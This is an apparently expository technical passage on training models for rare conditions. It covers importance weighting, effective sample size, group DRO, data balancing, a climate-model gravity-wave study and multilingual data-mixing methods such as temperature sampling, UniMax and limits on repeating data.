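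Engineers can also change how often each image appears in training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines three ways to balance classes, which also work for operating conditions. Upweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples, upsampling draws them more often, and subsetting discards common examples until every class is the same size.

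Upweighting and upsampling have the same effect on average, but they differ in the small steps a network takes as it learns from random batches of images. If the carmaker upweights night images and uses batches of 32, about 73% of the batches contain no night image, and in the rest a single night image can outweigh all the other images combined. If it upsamples them instead, each batch contains about 16 night images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that upsampling makes the steps less erratic. In their experiments, networks trained with upsampling learned faster but were more prone to overfitting the scarce data.

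### Effective sample size

An average that relies heavily on a few examples is less precise. If each measurement has variance $s^2$, a weighted average of them has variance $s^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An unweighted average of $n$ measurements has variance $s^2/n$, so the weighted data are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted examples. This is the effective sample size.

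To give day and night equal influence, the carmaker can assign each day image a weight of 1 and each night image a weight of 100. The weights add up to 20,000 and their squares to 1,010,000, so the effective sample size is 20,000²/1,010,000 ≈ 396. The carmaker has 10,100 images, but an average that weights day and night equally is only as precise as one from 396 images. Matching the 20% night exposure instead loses less precision, with an effective sample size of about 2,155.

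These figures apply to quantities that the model estimates from day and night images together. An average over the night images alone has the precision of 100 images, whatever weight they all share.

### Choosing smaller weights

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that full importance weights are usually too large, because they remove the mismatch between training and use without regard to the added variance. They work this out for a linear model. Suppose the drone maker predicts power from sensor readings, and strong wind raises the power by an amount $\Delta$ that the model has no way to represent. Let $r$ be the training share of strong wind, $p$ its target share and $v$ the share of the total weight that the drone maker gives it. With $k$ coefficients and noise variance $s^2$, the error without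 noise is approximately

$$\text{Error}(v) \approx \Delta^2\left[p(1-v)^2 + (1-p)v^2\right] + \frac{s^2 k}{n_{\text{eff}}(v)}$$

The first term is squared bias and is smallest at $v=p$, which means full importance weights. The second is variance and is smallest at $v=r$, which means no weighting. The best share lies between them:

$$v_{\text{best}} = \frac{p + \eta r}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{s^2 k}{n\,\Delta^2\,r(1-r)}$$

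With 10,000 calm flights, 100 flights in strong wind, 100 coefficients, $s^2=\Delta^2=1$ and a target of half and half, the errors are:

| Share of weight on strong wind | Effective sample size | Squared bias | Variance | Error without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no weighting) | 10,100 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 25% (best) | 1,430 | 0.311 | 0.070 | 0.381 |
| 50% (full weights) | 396 | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.503 |

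Full weighting does no better here than no weighting, even though it produces exactly the mix the drone maker is aiming for. With more data, $\eta$ shrinks and the best share moves towards 50%. For a model with only 10 coefficients, the best share would already be about 46%.

Engineers rarely know $\Delta$, so Holstege and colleagues choose the weights by experiment. They hold back part of the training data and weight it fully to match the target. They then train on the rest with various weights and keep the weights that give the lowest error on the held-back data. This method generally improved both average and worst-group accuracy on standard image and text datasets, and it helped most when the dataset or its rare groups were small.

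Two simpler methods also give smaller weights. Clipping sets a maximum weight. If a night image may count no more than 20 times as much as a day image, night gets 17% of the total weight and the effective sample size is 2,880. Softening raises the weights to a power below one. The square root turns the ratio of 100 into 10, which gives night 9% of the weight and an effective sample size of 6,050. Developers of multilingual models use a form of softening called sampling temperature. The cap and the power are also complexity settings, and raising either one reduces the bias that comes from the wrong mix but increases variance.

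### When weights have no effect

Weights matter only when the model has to fit one condition less closely to fit another more closely. Reweighting by condition doesn't change the drone maker's local averages, because all the flights in a window come from the same condition and so have the same weight. A network that can fit every training example doesn't face this trade-off either.

Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each and weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared at most weights. They then took a majority vote among nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and the resulting labels agreed on 82% of test images on average. Single runs that differed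 only in their random initialization agreed on 78%. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached the same conclusion in a small replication.

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, explains much of this. Let $z$ be the network's score for an example, which is positive when the answer is right and larger when the network is more confident. For large $z$ the loss is about $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by 100 gives

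$$100\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-4.6)}$$

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as lowering the score by 4.6. This makes a big difference while scores are small. But once the network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by raising all the scores together, and a difference of 4.6 hardly matters when the scores are in the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account. In the linear case, training approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and repeating an example doesn't move that boundary.

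Importance weights keep some of their effect if something stops the network's scores from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, did this, but dropout did not. Stopping training early also works. Engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but the results with the more extreme importance weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. A carmaker may therefore see the importance weights work after brief training, then lose the benefit by training longer.

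Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They use a loss that falls like $1/z$, where $z$ is the score, so a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the score by 100, which matters however large the scores become. They trained networks until they classified every training image correctly, and their reweighted loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

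Wang and colleagues also found that weights larger than the standard ones worked better. Their result differs from Holstege and colleagues', but the two analyses cover different situations. Holstege and colleagues' formula is for a linear model with far more examples than coefficients, where the weights fully affect the fit, while Wang and colleagues study models that fit every training example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) likewise finds that the best weights depend on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and that the standard ratio isn't optimal.

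### Training for the worst condition

Fixed weights require the engineers to decide in advance how much each condition should count. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the training process adjust the weights instead. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the network whose highest training loss in any group is as low as possible:

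$$\min_\theta\ \max_c\ \text{Loss}_c(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The algorithm alternates between changing the weights and changing the network:

1. Give every condition the same weight.
2. Pick a condition at random and draw a few training examples from it.
3. Compute their loss $\ell$ and multiply the condition's weight by $e^{\gamma\ell}$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size.
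4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on those examples, in proportion to the condition's weight.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose the losses are 0.20 at night and 0.04 by day, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. If neither loss changed over 100 draws from each condition, night would end up with about five times the weight of day ($e^{1.6}$). But the extra weight should lower the night loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

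Noise can prevent this. The carmaker's night images have a noise level of 0.05, which is higher than the total daytime error of 0.04. The loss on night images can't fall below about 0.05 unless the network memorises them. The algorithm would therefore keep moving weight to night images until the daytime loss also rose to about 0.05, even if the detector was already as good at night as the camera allowed.

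### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a useful but sometimes misleading clue. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The table gives the accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and on average:

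| Regularisation | What training minimises | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images | Average, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Standard | Worst-group loss | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong weight decay | Average loss | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Strong weight decay | Worst-group loss | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
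| Early stopping | Worst-group loss | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

With standard regularisation, both networks classified every training image correctly, so group DRO had almost no training loss to act on in any group. The two methods had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%, on the celebrity photographs also used in the pruning experiments. Sagawa and colleagues describe the methods as performing similarly under standard regularisation, but group DRO was already 17 points better on the bird photographs, and their explanation doesn't account for this gap.

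Weight decay 10,000 times stronger than usual stopped the networks from fitting all the training images. The network trained on average loss then classified only 35.7% of the rare group's training images correctly. Group DRO kept the rare group's training accuracy high, and that accuracy carried over to new images much better.

These results support the argument about complexity settings in a large network. With group DRO, stronger weight decay slightly lowered average accuracy but raised worst-group accuracy by almost eight points, so an engineer tuning for the average would have chosen a network that was too flexible for the rare group. Stronger regularisation worked only in combination with group DRO, and without group DRO the rare group went from overfitted to underfitted.

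Even with strong weight decay, the smallest group's test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_c}$ to each group's loss, where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they chose using validation data. This makes training focus more on small groups, because their training loss underestimates their error on new data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

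Fixed weights that gave each group equal influence did nearly as well as group DRO on the birds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% after tuning. The difference was much larger on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Fixed weights reached 64.8% there, slightly worse than no weighting (66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights overemphasised a rare group that was already easy to fit.

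### Larger networks and discarded data

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes with fixed weights on the training examples. On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Larger networks had a lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%.

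Discarding images until every group was as small as the rarest one reversed the trend, and larger networks then did better on the worst group too. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the celebrity photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The smallest network, trained on all the photographs with reweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

They explain this by how many examples a network has to memorise. A large network can rely on the background and memorise the few birds in the wrong place, or it can rely on the bird and memorise every image, common or rare, in which the bird is hard to make out. They argue that training favours whichever solution needs less memorising, which is relying on the background when there are thousands of common images. Discarding common images reduces the number the network would have to memorise if it relied on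 the bird, while reweighting leaves that number unchanged.

The harm from larger networks therefore depends on a misleading clue. In simulations, the harm disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues removed the clue or made the groups equal in size. This limits what the result implies for the carmaker. In the bird photographs, the rare group contradicts a pattern that holds in the common ones, but darkness doesn't change whether something is a person. If the detector relies on clues that mislead it only after dark, such as a shadow next to the person, a larger network could make detection at night worse. Otherwise, it may well help.

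*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) qualifies the result further. It finds that larger pretrained networks usually do better on the worst group when the classes are suitably balanced, but can do worse when the classes are imbalanced or the balancing method is wrong.

### Simpler ways to balance

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether group DRO is worth the trouble. They compared it with simpler methods on the birds, the celebrities, MultiNLI and a set of online comments, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

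| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Change with only weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 73.5% | −9.4 points | 39 |
| Showing rare groups more often | 78.4% | −12.0 points | 33 |
| Discarding data from common groups | 78.8% | −1.5 points | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | −10.3 points | 39 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from its results on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data was slightly better on average. Discarding data was also the only method that hardly depended on regularisation, as expected from the explanation of why weights lose their effect. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

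The choice of validation measure mattered more than the choice of method. Group DRO lost 14.9 points and discarding data lost 10.4 when settings were chosen for the best average validation accuracy instead of the best worst-group accuracy. The carmaker should therefore keep some night images for validation, even though this leaves fewer for training.

Discarding data would leave the carmaker with 100 day images and 100 night images. Such small sets were enough in the experiments partly because the networks had already learned general features from other images or text. Last-layer retraining is a compromise. The engineers hold back a small balanced set, train the whole network on the rest of the data, then retrain only the final layer on the balanced set. The detector could then learn what a person looks like from the day images, and retraining on the balanced set would adjust how much it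 relies on each feature.

Last-layer retraining sometimes helped even when the held-back set was as unbalanced as the training data, which puzzled researchers. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the retraining changed the shape of the decision boundary, but their experiments didn't support this. They concluded that it works mainly by improving the balance between groups. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-back set had the same group balance as the training set.

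No method wins consistently in recent comparisons. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models more than balanced last-layer retraining did, but group DRO took longer to train and lowered accuracy for the common groups on one artificial dataset. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied standard group DRO to the task of assigning codes to text. The average group loss fell, but so did the main accuracy score, by 2.1 points. A version with more stable weights raised that score by 1.1 points.

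Some methods don't use groups and instead give more weight to the examples with the highest loss. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested this on tabular data. Average worst-group accuracy across five datasets fell from 47.3% with no extra weight to 37.1% with the strongest weighting. A high loss can mean that an example is rare, but it can also mean that its label is wrong or its answer is uncertain, and giving those examples more weight doesn't help the rare group.

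### Rare winds in a climate model

Yang and Gerber (2024), in *Overcoming set imbalance in data driven parameterization*, studied a rare condition that has no sharp boundary. Their networks predict the effect of gravity waves, ripples in the atmosphere that storms and mountains set off. The waves carry momentum upwards and speed up or slow down the wind where they break. Most are too small for a climate model's grid, so the model estimates their effect with a physics-based formula, which the networks learn to imitate. The formula uses the same inputs as the networks, so nearly all of the networks' error should be bias or variance.

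Each example has 83 inputs: the east–west wind and the temperature at 40 heights, plus surface pressure, latitude and longitude. After much trial and error, Yang and Gerber found a single number that identified many of the difficult cases. This is the wind range, the strongest east–west wind in the column minus the weakest:

$$\text{wind range} = \max_i u_i - \min_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the wind at height $i$, and eastward and westward winds have opposite signs. The most common wind range is about 50 metres per second. For one of the networks, the share of predictions with an error below 5 metres per second per day fell as the range grew:

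| Wind range (m/s) | Share of predictions with an error below 5 m/s per day |
|---|---|
| 50 | over 90% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 150 | 70% |
| 200 | 30% |

Above about 125 metres per second, predicting no effect at all would have been more accurate than any of the four networks they trained.

Profiles with a large wind range are both rare and harder to learn. In a typical profile, waves break where the local wind matches their speed. When the wind varies a lot with height, many waves break or get filtered out low down, so the effect higher up depends on the whole column. The drone example has the same combination of scarce data and a more complicated relation, since the drone's power curve bends sharply in strong wind.

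### Repeating the rare profiles

Yang and Gerber divided the wind ranges into 100 bins of equal width and changed how often training used each bin. If a bin holds a share $r_b$ of the data, its repeat rate is

$$\alpha_b = \min\left\{(1-t) + t\,\frac{1/100}{r_b},\ 100\right\}$$

With $t=0$ the mix is unchanged, and with $t=1$ every bin would count equally if there were no cap. Suppose a common bin holds 4% of the data and a rare one 0.001%. With $t=0.05$, training uses each common profile 0.96 times per epoch on average and each rare one about 51 times. With $t=0.2$, the cap reduces the rare profile's rate from about 201 to 100. Without the cap, $t$ plays the same role as the compromise parameter in Holstege and colleagues' formula, which is best set to $1/(1+\eta)$.

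They applied these rates both by repeating profiles and by weighting the loss, with six values of $t$ from 0.05 to 0.6. They tried two network designs, each in two sizes of about 350,000 and 700,000 parameters. WaveNet has a separate branch for each height. The encoder-dense-decoder, or EDD, compresses the profile, processes it as a whole and expands it. Before any rebalancing, the EDD networks were more accurate.

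Rebalancing hardly changed the error for common winds, but its effect on rare winds depended on the network. When Yang and Gerber repeated rare profiles in the large EDD's training data, its error on rare winds fell sharply on that data but rose above the original level on unseen data, and larger values of $t$ raised it further. In the other three networks, most values of $t$ modestly reduced the error on unseen rare winds.

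Yang and Gerber suggest that WaveNet had been underfitting the rare winds, so extra emphasis on them helped it learn a real pattern. The large EDD may already have learned what it could, and further emphasis taught it accidental details of the training profiles. Network size can't be the whole explanation, because the large WaveNet had about as many parameters and did not overfit.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. When the large EDD was trained with a weighted loss instead of repeated profiles, at the same rates, it did not overfit, and three of the six values of $t$ slightly reduced its error on unseen rare winds. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that upsampling overfits more easily than upweighting, but weighting had no such advantage for the other three networks. The best value of $t$ also varied without a clear pattern, so some of the differences may be chance variation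 between training runs.

### Correcting the average error in each bin

Yang and Gerber also tried a correction that needs no retraining. For each bin, they calculated the average difference between the correct profile and the network's prediction, and added it to later predictions in that bin. They call this bias removal, although it corrects the average error of one trained network, not the average error over many training sets.

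The correction helps only if the network's errors within a bin tend to be in the same direction. It would not help a detector whose errors on lit and unlit streets cancel out over the night. A bin with few examples also gives an unreliable average.

The final test ran the networks in a full climate model for 40 simulated years after a 20-year warm-up. They produced a stable and realistic climate, but rebalancing made no statistically significant difference. One measure was the length of the cycle of wind reversals high above the equator, which gravity waves largely drive. The cycle took 35.0 months (±2.5) with the original formula and 38.4 months (±6.6) with the small EDD before rebalancing. In five versions with rebalancing, bias removal or both, it took between 36.4 and 39.7 months. Four of the five came closer to 35 months than the unmodified network, but the uncertainties are too large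 to establish an improvement.

Either the errors in rare winds don't matter much for this cycle, or the reduction was too small to affect it. Lower error in a rare condition therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system works better. Yang and Gerber also say their data may not contain enough of the variety found in rare winds. Repeating the same profiles can't add that variety and may only make the network overfit them.

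## Repeating scarce data: the evidence from multilingual models

Developers of multilingual language models repeat scarce data on a far larger scale than Yang and Gerber did with rare winds. Each language can count as an operating condition, and coverage is uneven. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that in mC4, a collection of web text, English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba, the smallest language.

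These models learn by predicting hidden or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can measure the loss on unseen text in each language, so they can see a model underfit one language and overfit another in the same training run. But the loss in Yoruba isn't directly comparable with the loss in English, because some text is harder to predict, just as night images may be noisier than day images.

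### Temperature sampling

The usual way to balance languages is temperature sampling. If language $l$ has an amount of text $n_l$, its share of the training examples is

$$q_l = \frac{n_l^{1/T}}{\sum_k n_k^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ each language keeps its natural share, and at very high temperatures all languages get nearly equal shares.

Suppose one language has 1,000 times as much text as another. At a sampling temperature of $T=5$, the larger one has a weight of $1000^{1/5} \approx 3.98$ and the smaller one a weight of 1, so the smaller one makes up 1/4.98, or about 20%, of the average batch. The model then makes about 251 passes over the smaller language for each pass over the larger one. In general, this number is the size ratio raised to the power $1-1/T$, so temperature sampling is a softened form of importance weighting.

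| Temperature | Small language's share of training | Passes over it per pass over the large language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 3.33 | 11% | 126 |
| 5 | 20% | 251 |
| 100 | 48% | 933 |

Chung and colleagues list temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33 for well-known multilingual models. Translation researchers have mostly used a temperature of 5, according to *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022).

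### Underfitting and overfitting in one training run

Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on 107 languages and language variants. At a temperature of 1, the loss in Yoruba stayed far above the loss in English, and using a larger model did little to close the gap. At a temperature of 3.33, the largest model clearly overfitted Yoruba, the middle one overfitted slightly, and the smallest showed no obvious overfitting. When they trained the smallest model for longer, it also began to overfit after about 300,000 steps. A temperature that looks safe in a short experiment with a small model can therefore be too high for the final model.

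*Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (Choi, Xin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English, Hindi, Swahili, Gujarati and Gaelic. English had 16,745 times as much text as Gaelic. At a sampling temperature of 3.33, the model reads the Gaelic text about 900 times for each pass over the English text. It overfitted the languages with little text before it had finished learning English.

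Training time controls a model's effective complexity, and no single training time suits every language in a multilingual model. If training stops when the Gaelic loss is lowest, the model still underfits English, but if it continues until English stops improving, the model overfits Gaelic.

Repetition also multiplies mistakes in the data. Chung and colleagues cite an audit of mC4's Marathi text in which only 40% of the documents were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language at all. Chung's team therefore removed documents whose language was uncertain before comparing sampling methods.

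### A cap on the number of passes

UniMax, the method that Chung and colleagues propose, limits repetition directly. Developers choose a total training budget and a maximum number of passes $N$, and the algorithm divides the budget as evenly as the cap allows:

1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. Divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.
3. If an equal share would mean more than $N$ passes over the smallest remaining language, give that language exactly $N$ passes. Otherwise give it the equal share.
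4. Subtract that amount from the budget and return to step 2 with the next language.

For example, suppose three languages have 1, 30 and 1,000 billion characters, the budget is 300 billion and the cap is 4 passes. An equal share would be 100 billion characters, but the smallest language reaches its cap at 4 billion. Splitting the rest equally would give the other two 148 billion each, but the middle language reaches its cap at 120 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 176 billion.

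| Text available (characters) | UniMax | Temperature 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 billion (4 passes) | 26 billion (26 passes) |
| 30 billion | 120 billion (4 passes) | 71 billion (2.4 passes) |
| 1,000 billion | 176 billion (0.18 passes) | 203 billion (0.20 passes) |

On a question-answering benchmark in nine languages, models trained with UniMax had a higher average score than models trained with sampling temperatures of 1 and 3.33, at all three model sizes. The margin was sometimes small. After longer training, the smallest model scored 83.1 with UniMax, 82.8 at a temperature of 3.33 and 81.2 at a temperature of 1. The English score was only about 1% higher at a temperature of 1 than with UniMax, even though English made up 47.7% of the training at that temperature and about 1% with UniMax.

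The exact cap hardly mattered in these tests, where caps of 1, 5 and 10 passes gave scores of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8. But a cap of one pass would be a poor choice for a very long training run, because the smallest languages would almost disappear from the mix.

### Changing the mix during training

Choi and colleagues split training into two phases to deal with the conflict over training time. They trained the model on English alone, reset the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and then trained it on all five languages together. This gave better results than a fixed mix in every language except Hindi, with the largest gains in Swahili, Gujarati and Gaelic. Resetting the learning rate halfway through training on a fixed mix also helped, but less.

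They looked for the reasons using smaller translation models. One was trained to translate English into French, with 41 million example sentences, and into Romanian, with 610,000. Training on French first and then on a mix of both languages gave a lower Romanian loss than any fixed mix they tried, even though the model was trained on fewer Romanian examples. The model began the second phase with useful knowledge from French, and the phase was short enough to include a lot of Romanian without overfitting. Stronger dropout did not produce the same gain. When the second phase contained only Romanian, the model forgot French and overfitted Romanian. The two-phase method gave no advantage with French and Chinese, which both have plenty of data.

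Li and colleagues propose nearly the opposite order. Their starting point is that upsampling learns faster than upweighting but overfits more easily. The gap in speed grows as the intended mix moves away from the natural one. Let $p_l$ be a language's natural share and $q_l$ its intended share. If single examples have gradients, which determine the training steps, of about equal size, the average squared gradient is larger with upweighting than with upsampling by a factor of

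$$\sum_l \frac{q_l^2}{p_l}$$

For the two languages with a size ratio of 1,000 to 1, this factor is about 41 at $T=5$. In a translation experiment, Li and colleagues measured a variance in gradient size of 2.25 with upweighting and 0.62 with upsampling. Both methods reached the same loss after long enough training.

They therefore start at a temperature of 5, so that the model learns the small languages quickly, and switch to 1 halfway through, before it overfits them. They call this Cooldown. The table gives their losses on unseen text in four languages, ranging from English, with 2,733 billion tokens, to Swahili, with 1 billion. DoReMi, in the last row, trains small models to find a mixture that lowers the loss of the worst-performing languages.

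| Method | English | Italian | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| Temperature 5 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Temperature 100 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| Large languages first | 2.77 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| UniMax | 2.98 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 3.06 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| DoReMi | 2.89 | 2.63 | 2.51 | 2.89 |

Cooldown did better than a constant temperature of 5 in every language. It also did better than training on the large languages first, but this isn't a good test of Choi and colleagues' method, which is meant for cases where repetition is harmful. Repetition was probably not yet harmful in these runs, since Swahili loss was lower at a temperature of 100 than at 5.

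Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models either on all languages at once or on a few large languages first. They found that the loss in the other languages took different paths but ended at about the same level. English loss ended lower when English came first, but those models were also trained on more English. The result for the other languages is a weighted average, so it could hide an improvement or decline in the smallest ones.

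### Competition for capacity

Besides repetition, competition between languages for the model's limited capacity can make a language do badly in a shared model. What the model learns from one language can also help or harm its performance on another. Comparing models of different sizes helps to separate the effects of repetition from those of competition, because a larger model eases competition for capacity but overfits repeated text sooner.

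Shaham and colleagues studied translation from English into 15 languages, with between 156,000 and 52 million example sentences each. For each language they compared a shared model's loss with that of a model trained on that language alone:

$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

A negative value means that sharing did harm. In one series of models, Spanish had 15.2 million sentences, a fifth of the data. Sharing severely harmed Spanish in the models with 11 and 44 million parameters, did no harm at 176 million, and clearly helped at 704 million. In another test, Spanish had 3.8 million sentences and the other languages had 32 times as many. The largest model's loss on Spanish in that test was more than 10% lower than that of a model trained only on Spanish.

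Shaham and colleagues also varied the temperature from 1 to 5. In the two smaller models, a higher temperature generally helped the small languages and hurt the large ones. In the two larger models, temperatures of 3 and above did worse, and a temperature of 1 or 2 was often better than 5 for both small and large languages. Some of the apparent conflict between languages therefore comes from models that are too small or temperatures that are too high.

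Foroutan and colleagues separated the effect of adding English from the effect of removing other text. With the total budget fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English above about 40% increased the loss in other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, those languages were largely unaffected, even when English made up 60% of the data. The increase in loss under the fixed budget therefore came from training on less text in the other languages.

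They then increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40% of the data. With natural shares for the other languages, the English loss was 2.678 at both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. Even at 25 languages, where the losses were almost identical, English benchmark scores were about seven points lower with temperature sampling (43.2% against 50.1%). Models with similar loss on unseen text, the main measure in most of these experiments, can therefore differ in ways that matter in use.

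Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated the cost of adding languages from a set of 774 training runs. For $K$ languages with equal shares, a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens per language has a loss of approximately

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

The positive exponent means that a model needs more capacity as languages are added, and the negative one means that it needs slightly less text in each language. By this formula, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can avoid raising the loss in any of them by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The estimate ignores repetition, so it may not hold for languages whose text runs out.

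### Transfer between languages

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much each of 38 languages helps or harms the others. They compared a model trained half on one language and half on another with a model trained on the first alone. A score of zero means the second language neither helps nor harms. Pairs that share a script showed less harm, averaging −0.23 compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. They trained models on only 80 of the pairs and estimated the other scores from other training runs.

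Similarity between languages seems to matter most when a language has little text of its own. When Shaham and colleagues used only 118,000 Spanish sentences, French helped a large enough model more than Chinese did, but the difference disappeared with all 15.2 million. Foroutan and colleagues compared English and Russian as the main language alongside a group of mostly Slavic languages. The two worked equally well when the main language made up no more than half of the training data. Above about 60%, when little text remained in the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

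Transfer also affects whether a language should have its own model. Longpre and colleagues compared training a new model on one language with continuing to train an existing multilingual model on it. The multilingual model performed better until the new model had trained on 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A language with 1 billion tokens would need well over 100 passes to reach that point, and the comparison does not account for the effects of that much repetition.

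### How many passes help

A common rule, from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), is that up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new text. More recent experiments show that the limit depends on model size, the amount of text and the other data in the mix.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on a single source, mostly English web text. A token read a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. For models with up to 361 million parameters, they found that replacing new text with $R$ passes over $U$ unique tokens raises the loss, in bits per byte of text, by about

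$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. With 300 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, four passes cost about 0.003. With only 500 million tokens, the same four passes cost about 0.038.

This explains why larger models tolerate less repetition of the same text. With 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4. The best number also depended on the kind of text. After 16 passes, a small model's loss on computer code had risen 0.16 above its minimum, while its loss on books had not risen.

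The spacing of repeats also matters. Training on each block of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 compared with spreading the passes over the whole run. Chai and Xiong also tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, which is similar to image augmentation. This hurt performance at four passes or fewer but lowered the loss by 0.154 at 16 passes.

Their models had no weight decay or dropout, so the limits may be higher with regularisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a 140-million-parameter model with strong weight decay did best with 32 passes, the highest number tried at that size.

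Scarce text can also be usefully repeated more times when it is mixed with plentiful text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 experiments, many of them with a small amount of German in a large amount of English. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. They suggest that the steady supply of new English text acts as regularisation. Larger models overfitted the German text sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller ones, provided that German made up a suitable share of the mixture. With 50 million German tokens, the share that gave the best number of passes was 9.5% for their smallest model and 1.9% for one about five times as large.

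The limit on repetition was lower when the scarce text made up most of the training data. Wang and Kanamori (2026) set its share at 80% in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. On scientific and mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. With 520 million parameters, 8 passes did better than 16 in all 12 paired comparisons and needed half as much training.

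Dataset size affects the best number of passes in two opposite ways. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that the benefit of further passes fades later for larger datasets. But in Sedova and colleagues' mixtures with two scarce sources, the best number of passes was about 30 for the smallest datasets and below 7 for the largest. A smaller dataset needs more passes to fill a useful share of the same training run.

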